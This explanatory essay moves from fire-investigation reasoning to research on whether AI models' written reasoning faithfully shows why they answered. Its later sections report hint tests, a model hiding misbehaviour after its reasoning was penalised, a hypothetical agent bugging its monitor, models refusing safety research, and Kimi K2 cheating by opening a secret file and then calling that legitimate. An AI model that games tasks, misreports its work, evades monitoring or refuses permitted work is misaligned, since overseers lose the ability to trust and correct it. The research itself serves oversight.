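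In an Ohio case with a different result, an insurer claimed that a contractor's employee had started a fire by dropping a cigarette, although nobody found one. The contractor called this negative corpus, but in 2013 a federal court let the insurer's experts testify. According to an account of the ruling by Cozen O'Connor, the insurer's law firm, the experts had facts that pointed to the cigarette as well as facts that excluded other causes. The employee smoked a pack a day, had smoked in the building before, was the only smoker on the crew and had worked in the area of origin that day. That area had no electricity, which left fewer alternatives to exclude. One of the insurer's experts was Craig Beyler, who had also reviewed the Willis and Willingham cases for Texas. *The Perfect Storm* (Hewitt and McKenna, 2017) reports that his review found that the investigators in those cases did not follow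 the process of elimination properly.

Some investigators defend elimination in arson cases on similar grounds. In the podcast episode *Negative Corpus vs Process of Elimination*, Kuhlman and Owens discuss a commercial building where several small fires broke out at knee height. Sprinklers soaked the stacked cardboard, and a lone security guard was on duty. Kuhlman found no ignition source. He eliminated the possible causes one by one, used test burns to work out a timeline, and called the fires incendiary. The jury convicted. The conviction does not confirm that Kuhlman was right, since the jury relied on his testimony. But small fires destroy much less evidence than a fire that reaches flashover, and a single accident is unlikely to explain several separate fires.

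### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have debated the same weakness in scientific reasoning. Inference to the best explanation means comparing the available explanations and accepting the one that best explains the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that the chosen explanation may only be "the best of a bad lot". Before believing it, we need some reason to think that the true explanation is among those we compared, which the comparison itself does not provide.

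Lentini describes a case in which this almost certainly happened. A fire destroyed a restaurant in Lakewood, Colorado, in 1998, and experts for the insurer traced it to the basement. The only possible ignition source they found there was a fluorescent light, so they blamed the light. The part they suspected had a safety switch that still worked after the fire and cut the power at 232 °F (111 °C). With the switch bypassed, a similar part leveled off at 300 °F (149 °C). Wood ignites at well over 400 °F (204 °C). The experts relied on an unproven theory that long heating lowers the ignition temperature of wood, and the courts excluded their testimony. If that theory is wrong, the light could not have started the fire, and the real cause was never among the candidates they considered.

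One reply to van Fraassen is that an explanation should be good, not just better than its rivals. Alan Musgrave defended a version of inference to the best explanation with this requirement, and the fluorescent light would fail it. The requirement is less useful when the false explanation is a very good one, as poured petrol is for a charred floor that had another cause.

In a more ambitious reply, Peter Lipton argued that scientists can rank explanations reliably only if the background theories they use are at least roughly true. Scientists chose those theories through earlier comparisons of the same kind, so anyone who grants that scientists rank explanations well must also grant that their earlier lists often included something close to the truth. This is a reasonable defence of mature sciences, but by the same argument, false background theories make rankings unreliable. Investigators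 who believed that a wood fire could not melt aluminium therefore ranked explanations badly, as well as leaving some out.

Kyle Stanford raises a related objection in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), arguing that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of another that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists adopted. Charles Darwin, for example, does not seem to have seriously considered the kind of explanation of heredity that later replaced his own. Stanford thinks elimination is reliable only when we have reason to believe we have considered all the likely alternatives. Critics reply that modern science has far more people searching for alternatives than Darwin's did. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants can discourage unusual ideas.

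Stanford's argument mainly concerns fundamental theories about things nobody can observe. House fires are an easier case because researchers can burn more houses and the list of things that start fires changes slowly. But investigators still overlooked an important alternative for decades. Before the Lime Street tests, the prosecution's experts did not expect a sofa fire to spread as fast as it did, so they could not weigh that possibility properly.

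In 1890, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists who invent an explanation grow fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and begin to notice the facts that suit it. He recommended a "method of multiple working hypotheses", which meant developing every reasonable explanation from the start so that none becomes the favourite. He added that several causes may act together, as he thought rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust had done in forming the basins of the Great Lakes. In such a case, an investigator who rejects each cause because it can't explain the whole effect alone will miss the true explanation. Chamberlin's method produces a longer and fairer list of explanations, but nobody can tell from the list alone whether it is complete.

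### Ten indicators, one flashover

If an investigator can't rule out the alternatives, many weak signs may still add up to strong evidence, depending on why they occur together.

Suppose that 80 percent of poured-liquid fires reach flashover, compared with 60 percent of other fires. Suppose also that each of ten indicators appears in 90 percent of fires that reach flashover, whatever started them, and never appears without flashover. The probability of finding a given indicator is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if somebody poured a liquid and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if nobody did. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 0.72 / 0.54, or about 1.33.

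Now suppose the investigator finds all ten. If the indicators appear independently of one another once a room has reached flashover, the ratio is

(0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.6 × 0.9¹⁰) = 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33.

The ten indicators together provide exactly as much evidence of a pour as one does. The first shows that the room reached flashover, which is slightly more common after a pour. After flashover, each of the other nine has a 90 percent chance of appearing with or without a pour, so it adds no further evidence.

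An investigator who treated the ten indicators as independent evidence of a pour would multiply ten ratios of 1.33 together and get about 18. Starting from a probability of 50 percent, that would put the probability of a pour at 95 percent, when the correct figure is 57 percent. With twenty indicators, the mistaken ratio would be over 300, while the correct one would still be 1.33. Finding none of the ten would be more informative than finding them all. It would show that the room almost certainly did not reach flashover, and it would halve the odds of a pour.

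Few jurors or investigators multiply ratios, but anyone impressed by the number of signs makes the same mistake informally. Hewitt and McKenna cite an Illinois arson conviction that an appeals court upheld in 1993. The expert had relied on deep, blistered char on a restaurant's kitchen floor and on how quickly the fire took hold after the last employees left. Laboratory tests found no accelerant. The expert also testified that they had eliminated all other causes. Flashover could explain both the char and the speed, so the two signs together were little stronger as evidence than one alone. The elimination was only as reliable as the list of causes the expert had considered.

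### When evidence does add up

For two traces, E₁ and E₂, the combined likelihood ratio is always the ratio for E₁ multiplied by

P(E₂ | E₁ and H) / P(E₂ | E₁ and not-H).

This second factor is the strength of E₂ as evidence once E₁ is known. It equals the ordinary ratio for E₂ if the two traces are independent both when H is true and when H is false. In the flashover example it equals 1.

A laboratory report of petrol could add to the evidence from a floor mark in this way. In the earlier living room example, such a report had a likelihood ratio of about 6. Multiplying that by the floor mark's ratio of 1.33 gives about 8, which would raise a starting probability of 50 percent to 89 percent. The multiplication is correct only if flashover does not change the chance of a positive report. It might, because more plastic burns after flashover, and burning plastics release compounds that resemble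 some ignitable liquids.

Pieces of evidence are stronger together when whatever might make one misleading wouldn't affect the others. Petrol in the floorboards could have leaked from a mower, a neighbour who saw someone carrying a can could have misremembered, and a petrol receipt could be from someone filling a car. One innocent event is unlikely to explain all three. For the same reason, accounts from two neighbours who watched from different houses are stronger evidence than accounts from two who talked about the fire before the police arrived.

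The investigator can be the shared cause of agreement between indicators. If an investigator has already decided, mistakenly, that a fire was arson, that belief can affect how they read the floor, the windows and the wiring. The three readings may then agree even if the marks are unrelated.

### Why experience did not correct the error

The investigators who misread floor marks were often very experienced. Vasquez, for example, told the Willingham jury that nearly all of the 1,200 to 1,500 fires he had investigated were arson. The value of that experience as evidence depends on how often he found out whether he was right.

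In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them, usually through quick and clear feedback. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often meet both requirements and find out within minutes if they have misjudged how a fire will spread.

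An investigator who arrives the day after a fire rarely learns whether his conclusion was right. A confession may settle the matter, though some confessions are false. A conviction is poor feedback because the jury usually relied on the investigator's own testimony. If Vasquez had called 1,200 fires arson and half had been accidents, he could have missed all 600 mistakes and taken each of those fires as another example of what arson looks like.

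Vasquez's experience was also unrepresentative. He said about half of the arson fires he had investigated involved injuries or deaths. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with national figures of about 0.2 deaths and 1.2 injuries per 100 fires, and suggest that he was biased or trying to sway the jury. He may instead have been called to the worst fires, but that probably does not explain why he found arson about twice as often as his office as a whole.

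Test fires provide the feedback that casework lacks. After the exercise in which almost nobody located the origin of two fires, ATF instructors lit three more in Oklahoma City in 2007 and let them burn for different lengths of time. Seventy people at a seminar tried to pick the quarter of the room where each had started. Lentini gives the results:

| Time burning after flashover | Right, among those who chose a quarter |
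|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 84% |
| 70 seconds | 69% |
| 3 minutes | 25% |

Guessing would also give 25 percent. There was only one fire for each time, so differences in where the fires started or how air reached them could explain part of the drop. Six people declined to choose for the 70-second fire, which suggests that some investigators notice when the evidence is getting worse. Lentini writes that, as of 2020, no experiment had shown investigators correctly finding the origin after more than three minutes of such burning.

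If the shape of a burn mark does not reliably indicate a pour, investigators could have learned from feedback that they were unable to recognise pours by shape, but not how to do it.

### What investigators know about the suspect

Without feedback from the fire itself, an investigator may rely more on what people say about the suspect. In April 1993 a fire in Atlanta killed Patricia Carr, who had been having an affair. Her husband Weldon had found out and tapped their telephone. An anonymous caller told the fire department to "investigate very carefully". The department's investigator saw pour patterns and what he took for a trail of newspaper laid to spread the fire. A dog signalled an ignitable liquid at 12 places, but two laboratories tested the samples and found none.

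A jury convicted Carr, but Georgia's Supreme Court later ordered a new trial, which the state never held. According to Lentini, whom the trial judge had wrongly barred from testifying for the defence, a faulty light switch caused the fire. Many investigators of the time would have read the same marks the same way without hearing any gossip, so the case does not show that gossip changed what the investigator saw. To measure the effect of such information, researchers have to give different information to people who examine the same evidence.

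Such experiments on fire investigators are scarce, but a study of dogs trained to find drugs or explosives is relevant to fire scenes. Lisa Lit and colleagues (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, had 18 handlers and their dogs search rooms that contained no target scent. They told the handlers that pieces of red paper would mark the scent in some of the rooms. In 123 of 144 searches, the handler reported at least one signal. The dogs may have responded to their handlers' behaviour, or the handlers may have seen signals that the dogs did not give. In either case, a dog's signal would be weak evidence for a suspicion its handler already holds.

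The best-known experiments on people concern fingerprints. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints. They said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and told the examiners to ignore that information. In fact, each examiner had declared the pair they received a match about five years earlier. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original answer.

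Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, and the story was unusually suggestive. In a follow-up by Dror and David Charlton, six examiners re-examined pairs they had judged before. They changed 4 of 24 decisions when given information such as a suspect's confession or alibi, and 2 of 24 when given none, so some of the changes in the earlier experiment may have been ordinary inconsistency. Lynn Hall and Emma Player (2008) tested 70 fingerprint experts on the same print and found no significant difference between those who thought it came from a murder and those who thought it came from a forgery. But knowing that a crime is serious does not suggest which answer is right.

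These results suggest that case information matters most when it implies a particular answer and the trace is ambiguous. Floor marks after flashover are very ambiguous, and being told about a jealous husband suggests arson.

### Is context evidence?

Some forensic experts reply that using context is good reasoning. A motive does make arson more likely, and Bayes' rule requires people to use everything they know. This dispute became heated after Dror and colleagues (2021) asked 133 forensic pathologists about a young child's fatal head injury. All the pathologists got the same medical facts, but in one version the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and in the other the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Pathologists were more likely to rule the death a homicide in the first version. Critics objected that the experiment changed race and caretaker together,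 and that pathologists may reasonably consider who was looking after a child.

Context can be evidence, as the critics rightly say, but a court may count it twice. Suppose arson has a prior probability of 5 percent, a motive multiplies its odds by 5, and a floor mark multiplies them by 1.33. The correct probability is then 26 percent. If an investigator considers the motive when judging the mark, but reports the result as if it came from the mark alone, the jury will count the motive again and reach 64 percent.

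Investigators need some context to interpret a fire. Lentini's list of relevant information includes firefighters' observations, the weather, past defects in the building and what people were doing there before the fire. He lists debts, marital trouble, criminal records and gossip as potentially irrelevant, and would keep them from investigators until they have determined the cause. OSAC likewise recommends that fire investigation units reduce exposure to information the task does not require.

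It is sometimes hard to separate relevant information from irrelevant information. Lentini lists a history of fires as potentially irrelevant, but earlier fires in the same house could point to bad wiring as well as to an arsonist. A survivor's account may be the best evidence of where the fire began, and it may also reveal that the couple had been fighting. Somebody else could conduct the interviews and pass on only what is relevant to the fire. Investigators could also write down their conclusions from the physical evidence before they learn the rest, then record any later change and the reason for it. A court could then see whether an investigator changed their interpretation of the burn patterns after hearing about something like an affair.

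## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it answered

Fire investigators have to explain a burn mark themselves, but a language model often explains its own answer, either in its chain of thought or when asked. Readers naturally assume that the stated reason caused the answer. If a model writes that an applicant's income is too low and then advises against a loan, readers conclude that the low income led to the advice.

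At least three processes could have produced the same text. The model may have used the low income to reach its advice. Something else may have determined the advice, and the model then wrote a reason to fit it. Or the model may have used the income together with a factor the text omits, such as the applicant's address. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks whether a model's written steps are sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

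Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it reached its output. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 percent of them, the method or the safety argument relied on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35. These numbers are rough, because on a five-level scale the language model's rating was within one level of a human's for only 80 percent of a sample.

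People also often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in a 1977 paper cited by Barez and colleagues. A shopper may list sensible reasons for choosing a product when something in the surroundings influenced the choice. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected will explain an action started by one hemisphere even though the other, which handles language, has no access to the real cause. These findings show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be wrong, but they don't show how often a language model's explanations are wrong, because a model learns to explain itself in a different way.

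### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the model's output. Barez and colleagues break this down into four conditions. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

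Causal relevance means that each step makes a difference to the answer. The step "the longest side is 13" is irrelevant if the model would still answer 30 after someone changed that step to its opposite. Causal dependence means that the answer comes only from the reasoning. If the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the written geometry does not explain the answer.

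Written reasoning is complete if it discloses every factor that was critical to the answer, though it does not have to describe every internal calculation. It is sound if its steps follow the relevant standards of good reasoning, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, because a model that reasons badly and records that reasoning accurately has still explained itself faithfully. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness is not strictly required, although they later call the four conditions jointly necessary. Someone who wants to know why a model answered as it did can ignore soundness.

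A text can meet some of the conditions and fail others. Barez and colleagues describe three common failures:

| What happens | Conditions the text fails | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A hint or bias settles the answer, and the text argues for it on other grounds | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Change the prompt and see whether the answer changes |
| The text contains a mistake that the model corrects without comment | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Read the text closely |
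| The model takes a shortcut, and the text gives a longer method | Completeness | Examine the model's internal activity |

A silent correction would occur if the model wrote that the longest side was 16 and then added 13 to the other two sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have got 13 in a way the text does not show. A shortcut is much harder to notice, because the text reads well and its steps may have influenced the answer.

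### The hint test

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by introducing a factor that influences the answer. Like the people who lit the test fires, they then know one of the causes and can check whether the reasoning includes it.

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, the test arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their written explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

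According to Nostalgebraist's 2024 blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result rules out the simplest causal graph, question → reasoning → answer. If something in the question can change the answer while the reasoning stays roughly the same, it must affect the answer by a route other than the reasoning. But the reasoning did not stay entirely the same, since the models wrote arguments for whichever option they chose. The pattern could have changed the argument, which could then have produced the answer. In that case, the model did use its stated reasons but omitted what had led to them.

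In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried more explicit hints on two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download and run. Young first put each of 498 exam questions to a model without a hint and recorded the answer. The same question then went in again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, which Young had chosen at random. One hint stated that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, for example, and another that C came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted the hint as an influence only if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the one in the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning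 in those cases acknowledged the hint. The result is

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and knowing a model's size barely helped to predict it. DeepSeek-R1, the one model that Chen and colleagues had also tested, scored 74.8 percent in this study and 39 percent in theirs. Young suggests that the rates differ because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the method of judging as well as the model.

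The test also depends on knowing that the hint changed the answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a flaw in an earlier version of the test that Anthropic had used. In that version, the hint gave the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong, and the researchers took a correct second answer as proof that the model had used the hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions with no hint. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. When an answer changes by chance, the test can count the model's reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect, which makes the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Young reduced this problem by using hints that pointed to wrong answers and settings that keep a model's output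 as constant as possible.

Young also searched the models' reasoning and final replies for telltale words such as "professor". They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress in their replies what they have recognised in their reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted to select one answer, not to list its influences. Either way, people who see only the reply learn much less about hints than those who can read the reasoning.

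### What counts as acknowledging a hint

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 texts. The measured disclosure rate was 74.4 percent with a search for set phrases, 82.6 percent when three language models also voted on the texts that search had missed, and 69.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

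The overall rates conceal larger disagreements about particular hints:

| What the hint stated | Phrase search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97% | 54% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 69% | 36% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 81% | 78% |
| The answer comes from a database accessed without permission | 88% | 79% |

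When the hint was the professor's opinion, 883 texts passed the first method and failed the second, while only 2 did the reverse. Many of the 883 evidently mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. For example, a model might write that the professor favours C, then "check" the question independently and arrive at C. Such a text mentions the hint but misrepresents its role, because the model had given a different answer without the hint.

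Which classifier is better depends on what the reader needs. Any mention of the professor helps someone screening for outside influence, but a text that calls the professor's opinion irrelevant would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose C. The choice of classifier also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the phrase search and vote, and seventh by Claude's judgement.

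Even the classifier that detected the most acknowledgements found none in about one in six answers influenced by a hint. The finding that models leave hints out therefore does not depend on the choice of classifier, but comparisons between models, or between studies that used different classifiers, often do.

Written reasoning that omits the hint may still be right about everything else. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that incompleteness explains part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. That view seems too sweeping, because an omitted hint matters a great deal to someone checking for bias but much less to someone who only wants to check a proof.

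### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared a model's explanation with its internal activity. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model, they found two parallel calculations that together gave this answer. One estimated that the total was somewhere near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5.

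The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through whatever internal adjustments led to correct sums.

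The example is often cited as evidence against chain of thought, including by Barez and colleagues, but the model wrote its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have caused the answer, even if it was accurate. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because a model produces each piece of text from everything before it, including its own earlier steps. For example, a model that adds two long numbers in writing may well use the 1 it has just carried.

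Lindsey and colleagues also looked at three cases in which the written steps came before the final answer. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity showed that it did work out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation, so it seems to have guessed.

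In the last case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Internally, it had divided the user's answer by 5 to find the value it needed. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the 4, the 5 or the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. The written 0.8 probably helped produce the final 4, since 0.8 × 5 = 4, but the written reasoning didn't show that the model had derived 0.8 from the user's 4.

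A reader could not have told these cases apart by their writing style, but could have by changing the suggested answer in the question. When the researchers did this, the reasoning about the cosine always ended at the new suggestion, while the reasoning about the square root always ended at the correct value. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because their method, which works on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, worked on them, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

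### Taking the reasoning away

If a model settled on its answer before writing out its reasoning, it should give the same answer without writing any. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested this with 100 school mathematics problems. Each model solved a problem in writing and then had to give only the final number. The two answers differed in 54 percent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 percent for Gemini-3-flash.

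Mehta counts reasoning as faithful if the model's answer changes without it, and unfaithful if the answer stays the same. A changed answer is reasonable evidence that the written reasoning mattered, though some answers will change by chance, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it didn't. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can also work it out by adding eight sevens, and will get 56 either way. Similarly, an unchanged answer shows that the model could answer without the written steps, but not whether it used them when they were there.

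Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, made smaller changes, deleting one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checking whether the answer changed. With OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks. With GPT-5.4, it changed the answer only 0.1 percent of the time when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. They call such reasoning decorative.

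Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics rose from 2 percent to 96 percent when it could write out its reasoning, yet deleting a sentence of that reasoning changed the answer only about 1 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model needs the structure of written reasoning but that the particular steps are interchangeable. However, the model could usually recover its answer from a single sentence of the reasoning, so an equally good explanation is that the text repeats itself and several sentences each contain enough to finish the problem.

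A step in a model's written reasoning may have contributed to its answer even if the model gives the same answer without that step. Similarly, when two bullets strike a victim's heart at once, removing one would not have saved the victim, but that doesn't show that it was harmless. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a model reaches the same result by several internal routes, and another route takes over when researchers block one. They also warn that a changed answer doesn't necessarily show that an edited step mattered, because the edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that the answer changes for that reason alone.

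A model's written reasoning may leave out part of why it answered, even when every step matters. Basu and Chakraborty found that the models whose steps mattered most were also more easily swayed by a user's opinion. They measured relevance by deleting steps, so a high score doesn't show that the reasoning is complete.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, instead altered the models' internal activity. They had five small open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal activity at the moment of answering into thousands of separate features, which they treated as concepts. They then removed the concepts active both times and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

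The removal usually had a large effect, while removing the same number of other concepts had almost none. But the amount of overlap between the two occasions hardly predicted the size of the effect. Above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Some of the concepts that mattered most never appeared in the written text. Checking whether a model's reasoning and its internal activity concern the same topics would therefore reveal little about what caused the answer.

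Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the questions where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which are also where the case for trusting the reasoning is strongest.

### When a model cannot do without writing

METR argues that people should treat written reasoning as a scratchpad, not a confession. When a task needs more computation than a model can do in a single step, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain information about how it did the task. But a model can take in a simple hint such as "the answer is C" in one step, so leaving the hint out of its reasoning shows only that it didn't need to write it down.

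To test this, METR collected difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are nearly impossible to guess, and kept those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then added clues about the answers to the problems. Some clues gave the number outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. METR measured how often the model could decipher each clue without writing out any reasoning.

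METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been mislabelled. Written reasoning did far worse in all of the hint tests.

The result relies on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wondered what 16 plus 7 was. METR counts this as faithful because it includes the steps of the calculation, although the story about the dream is false. Under a strict definition, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were complex, because they often wrote out the calculation without saying where it came from.

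For many purposes, a model's written reasoning is enough to show why it answered as it did. METR gave one model's reasoning, without the original prompt, to a second model and asked whether the first had solved the problem or used a clue. The second model caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the first model did not need to write about them. Specialists also spent 119 hours trying to find prompts that would make models hide their use of a clue, but the odd texts that resulted were easy to flag.

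Those rates give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 26. If half of all runs used a clue, a flagged run would have a 96 percent chance of having used one. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be about 21 percent, so most flags would be false alarms. METR acknowledges that its error rates may be too high for some uses. It also told the models forcefully to use the clues, which may have made them mention clues more often. The runs with and without clues also involved different problems.

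METR expects a model's written reasoning to reveal complex misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, because the model would need to work it out in writing. It does not expect the same for simple influences, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a job application. The address in the loan case is a simple influence, so METR's results give little assurance that the model's stated reason for refusing a loan is complete.

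Barez and colleagues agree that written reasoning can be part of the computation on hard tasks, and they recommend assessing it task by task. They also mention experiments in which models solved more problems when researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before the answer. Some of the benefit of writing may come from the extra computation rather than the words, so a model's need to write before answering is weaker evidence that it used what it wrote. This is less of a problem for METR's results, because the models nearly always wrote out the steps needed to decipher the clue.

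Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, developers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed misbehaviour. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave. METR adds that models may eventually become intelligent enough to do complex tasks without written reasoning, and there would then be less reason to expect them to write down their steps.

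### What a stated reason is evidence for

A model's stated reason is evidence of what caused its answer only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to give that reason if something else had caused the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably have described carrying the 1 however it had added 36 and 59, because that is how people explain addition, so the likelihood ratio of that explanation is close to 1. The same is true of any respectable reason, such as low income for refusing a loan, if the model would give it whatever had produced the answer.

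An admission that the answer came from a hint is better evidence, since a model has little cause to write it unless the hint played a part. Silence is weaker evidence in the other direction. Suppose a hint changes 30 percent of answers, which is within the range that Young found for different models, and that 5 percent of texts credit a hint that made no difference, which is a guess. The probability that the hint changed the answer is then:

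| Share of influential hints that the reasoning discloses | If the text credits the hint | If the text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 12% |
| 25% | 68% | 25% |

At the lower disclosure rate, if the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint influenced the answer falls only from 30 percent to 25 percent. These figures also assume that the reader knows there was a hint. Nobody has measured how often reasoning mentions influences that researchers didn't plant.

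A model's stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the answer. If a doctor checks the model's argument for a diagnosis and finds it medically sound, the diagnosis has some support, however the model arrived at it. But the doctor has learned only about the patient, and the model may misdiagnose the next one for a reason that never appears in its explanations.

Testing whether a stated reason affected the answer requires changing the factor it cites and asking again. Because answers vary, the loan applicant could resubmit the form several times with a higher income, then several times with the original income and a different address. If only the new address changes the advice, the address mattered and the low income was not enough to cause a refusal. If neither change makes a difference, either factor may have been enough on its own, and the applicant would have to change both at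 once to find out.

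## From what a model does to why it did it

When an agent (a language model that uses tools to complete a task) does something alarming, its developer needs to know why. In 2026 Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz gave the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the software its developer uses to monitor it. The bug would look the same whether the agent was trying to disable the monitoring or had made a programming error.

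Researchers call the investigation of why a model did something "model forensics". Singh, Kroiz and their colleagues argue that a model's behaviour alone isn't enough to establish its motive, because many motives could lead to the same action.

An investigator thinking of human culprits would not consider some of those motives. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers had inserted false and defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception. Anthropic found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to take control of a model), which it had been trained to ignore.

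Refusals can be just as ambiguous. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two Claude models often refused to help with certain safety research, although none of the three models tested sabotaged it. A model that refuses to help make AI systems less self-preserving might be protecting itself. But Anthropic looked into similar refusals by a later model and found that the model may have taken the requests as attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

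### Misalignment or mistake

Singh's group calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ask nearly the same question about the failures they study. The answer affects what a developer should do next, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood its task but will do little for one that understood the task and disregarded it.

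The meanings of "knew" and "motive" are not obvious for a language model. The group uses "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what the model does across many situations, which doesn't require the model to have feelings or desires. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has warned that one part of a model's computation might drive an action while another part represents the same action as wrong. There may then be no single answer to whether the model knew the action was wrong.

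Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to find a secret number by making guesses and getting unreliable hints. In about three quarters of runs, it cheated by opening the file that contained the number. When they asked it afterwards whether its method had been legitimate, it said yes about 80 percent of the time. It never called the same conduct legitimate when they described it in the third person.

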